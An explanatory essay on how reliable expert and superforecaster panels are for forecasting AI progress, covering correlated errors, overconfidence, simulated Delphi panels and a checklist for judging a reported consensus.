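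MIT's Delphi study had 272 experts. Nobody knows how strongly their errors correlate, but if we assume a correlation of 0.3, they are equivalent to 272 / (1 + 271 × 0.3), or about 3.3, independent experts. The table shows the result under other assumptions.

| Experts | *r* = 0 | *r* = 0.1 | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 272 | 272 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

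Recruiting more people soon stops helping, because the effective number of independent experts cannot exceed 1/*r*, where *r* is the correlation between their errors. Ten experts whose errors correlate at 0.1 provide more independent information than 272 whose errors correlate at 0.3, so organisers with a limited budget should prioritise a varied group over a large one.

The spread of the answers doesn't show how much error the experts share. Suppose each expert's estimate of a risk is typically off by 10 percentage points and the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0.3. The shared part of the error moves all 272 answers together, so they vary around their own average by only about 8.4 points. An analyst who treated the answers as independent would calculate a standard error of about half a point for the average, when it is really 5.5 points. If *r* were 0.9, the experts would seem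 to agree more, because their answers would vary by only 3.2 points, but their average would typically be off by 9.5.

Organisers can estimate the correlation between experts' errors by checking whether experts tend to miss in the same direction on questions that have resolved. The tournament's AI results suggest that this correlation is well above zero for AI progress, but four closely related questions are too few to estimate its size.

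Adding members can make a panel worse if they know less than the rest. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports on a contest between AI forecasting bots and ten professional forecasters. A team of the ten best bots came within 0.26 points per question of the professionals, while a team of all 274 bots was 12.08 points behind. Many of the bots probably share errors, but the weaker ones also forecast badly, and we can't tell from the contest how much each problem contributed.

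### Overconfidence and disagreement

Studies reviewed by O'Hagan and by Colson and Cooke suggest that experts in other fields also tend to be overconfident. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) reports on more than 13,300 forecasts of stock-market returns that financial executives made over ten years. The actual return fell within the executives' 80% confidence ranges only 36% of the time.

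Executives in that study who answered at the same time were forecasting the same market, so one crash would make most of their forecasts wrong. The 13,300 forecasts therefore cover far fewer separate outcomes. Running a company's finances also doesn't teach anyone to predict share prices. But the gap between 36% and 80% is so large that neither point is likely to explain all of it.

When experts are overconfident, their disagreement is useful because it shows readers that some of them must be wrong. One test suggests that this warning works. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) ran a Delphi study in which a language model played all 50 experts, such as economists and policy analysts. The panel had up to five rounds to answer each of 100 yes-or-no Metaculus questions that had already resolved.

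The panel was wrong more often on questions where its answers varied more. The result just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053). Barrett and colleagues suspect that when the model has few reliable patterns to go on, its copies rely on different fragments of what it has learned and reach different answers.

If that is right, agreement carries some information. But like SaferAI's simulated experts, all 50 came from one model, so a misconception throughout its training data would produce close agreement on a wrong answer. The percentage scale could also explain part of the finding. Easy questions attract answers near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to differ, so they would show both less variation and fewer errors even if agreement itself carried no information. We also don't know whether human panels behave the same way.

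### What the misses don't prove

A defender of the panels can say that the tournament's AI results were a single surprise. If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But one cause, faster progress in language models, could have produced all four. If the outcomes were completely dependent, the combined chance could have been as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. Even perfectly calibrated forecasters should expect about one surprise of that size if they cover forty separate subjects.

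This is a fair defence of the tournament alone, but it is weaker for the record as a whole, because superforecasters also underestimated benchmark progress in Steinhardt's experiment, and LEAP's panelists did so after they had seen the earlier misses. The survey of forecasts for the end of 2025 is the counterexample. Its medians were nearly right on two of five benchmarks and fairly close on two more, but 20 points too low on Cybench, the set of hacking puzzles. Its forecasters were also looking less than a year ahead, which makes the task easier.

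The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. The tournament's superforecasters expected machines to be removing 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the experts expected 0.60 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, compared with forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50. So a reader can't correct the panels' forecasts by always expecting more progress.

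In both AI and climate technology, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Their better performance on AI may therefore reflect knowledge the superforecasters lacked, or just a tendency for people to be optimistic about the technology they work on.

Some people did overestimate how fast AI would progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described an especially fast route to AI that surpasses humans. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, calculated that measurable progress was at about 65% of the pace it described. They later raised the estimate to about 75%.

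A more important reply is that a panel could underestimate AI's benchmark scores and still be right about its effects on society. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and they were right. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark, and that real work is messier. He cites internal OpenAI data showing that the length of research tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the METR trend implied.

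But it doesn't follow that the panels' social forecasts are reliable. Revenue and use at work, which are closer to social outcomes than test scores are, also grew faster than most of them expected. And "no large effect yet" is an easy forecast over a short period, for the same reason that the no-change formula did well in the tournament. Forecasting will be harder if the economy begins to change.

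Group forecasts are also fairly accurate in general. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. Events happened about as often as the forecasts implied, although forecasts in some highly consequential areas were systematically biased. Because forecasts can be accurate on average and still be consistently wrong in one field, readers who care about AI need the record of forecasts about AI.

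### Checking a reported consensus

An investment newsletter gives a typical example of a consensus that readers may come across. Klement, in *How fast is AI going to develop?*, reports "a large agreement among experts, economists and superforecasters" that AI's economic impact will be moderate at best. The survey behind this claim asked 69 economists, 52 specialists in AI industry and policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. A reader can learn a good deal about such a claim from a few questions:

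1. **Do the people agree, or only the groups' averages?** Klement's groups gave similar typical answers, but he also describes wide disagreement inside each group about how fast AI will progress. Four divided groups can have the same median.
2. **What does the agreement depend on?** The respondents expected little extra growth if AI progress was slow or moderate, and substantial gains if it was rapid. Much of the agreement is about what would follow from each scenario, and the experts were divided over which one will happen.
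3. **Where did the experts get their information?** If their written reasons keep citing the same chart or report, the reader should count it once and find out how good it is.
4. **What did they think before they saw each other's answers?** Agreement in a Delphi study's first round is better evidence than agreement that appears only in the last, provided the experts hadn't already been following one another's work.
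5. **How have these people done on similar questions?** A record on elections says little about AI, and a record on benchmarks says only a little about employment. In the missed forecast about biology, specialists didn't realise how soon AI would match virologists on a laboratory test.
6. **Would a simple trend have done as well?** The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* extended a trend line to predict that AI would match superforecasters in November 2026, with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. The institute has since concluded, in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that AI has probably drawn level. The range was wide, but a panel that departs from a trend like this one should explain why it expects the trend to break.
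7. **Does the full report match the summary?** Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* complains that a blog post about one LEAP survey left out important nuance from the report. Good Judgment promotes superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but anyone can compare the two texts.

If the organisers publish only a panel's size and average, a reader can still try the effective-number formula with a few values of *r*. Suppose a regulator would act on a risk above 5%, a panel of 100 experts averages 8%, and each expert's estimate is typically off by 6 points. If their errors were independent, the average would have a standard error of 0.6 points, and the risk would almost certainly be above the threshold. With a correlation of 0.3 between errors, the standard error rises to about 3.3 points, which puts the average less than one standard error above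 the threshold.
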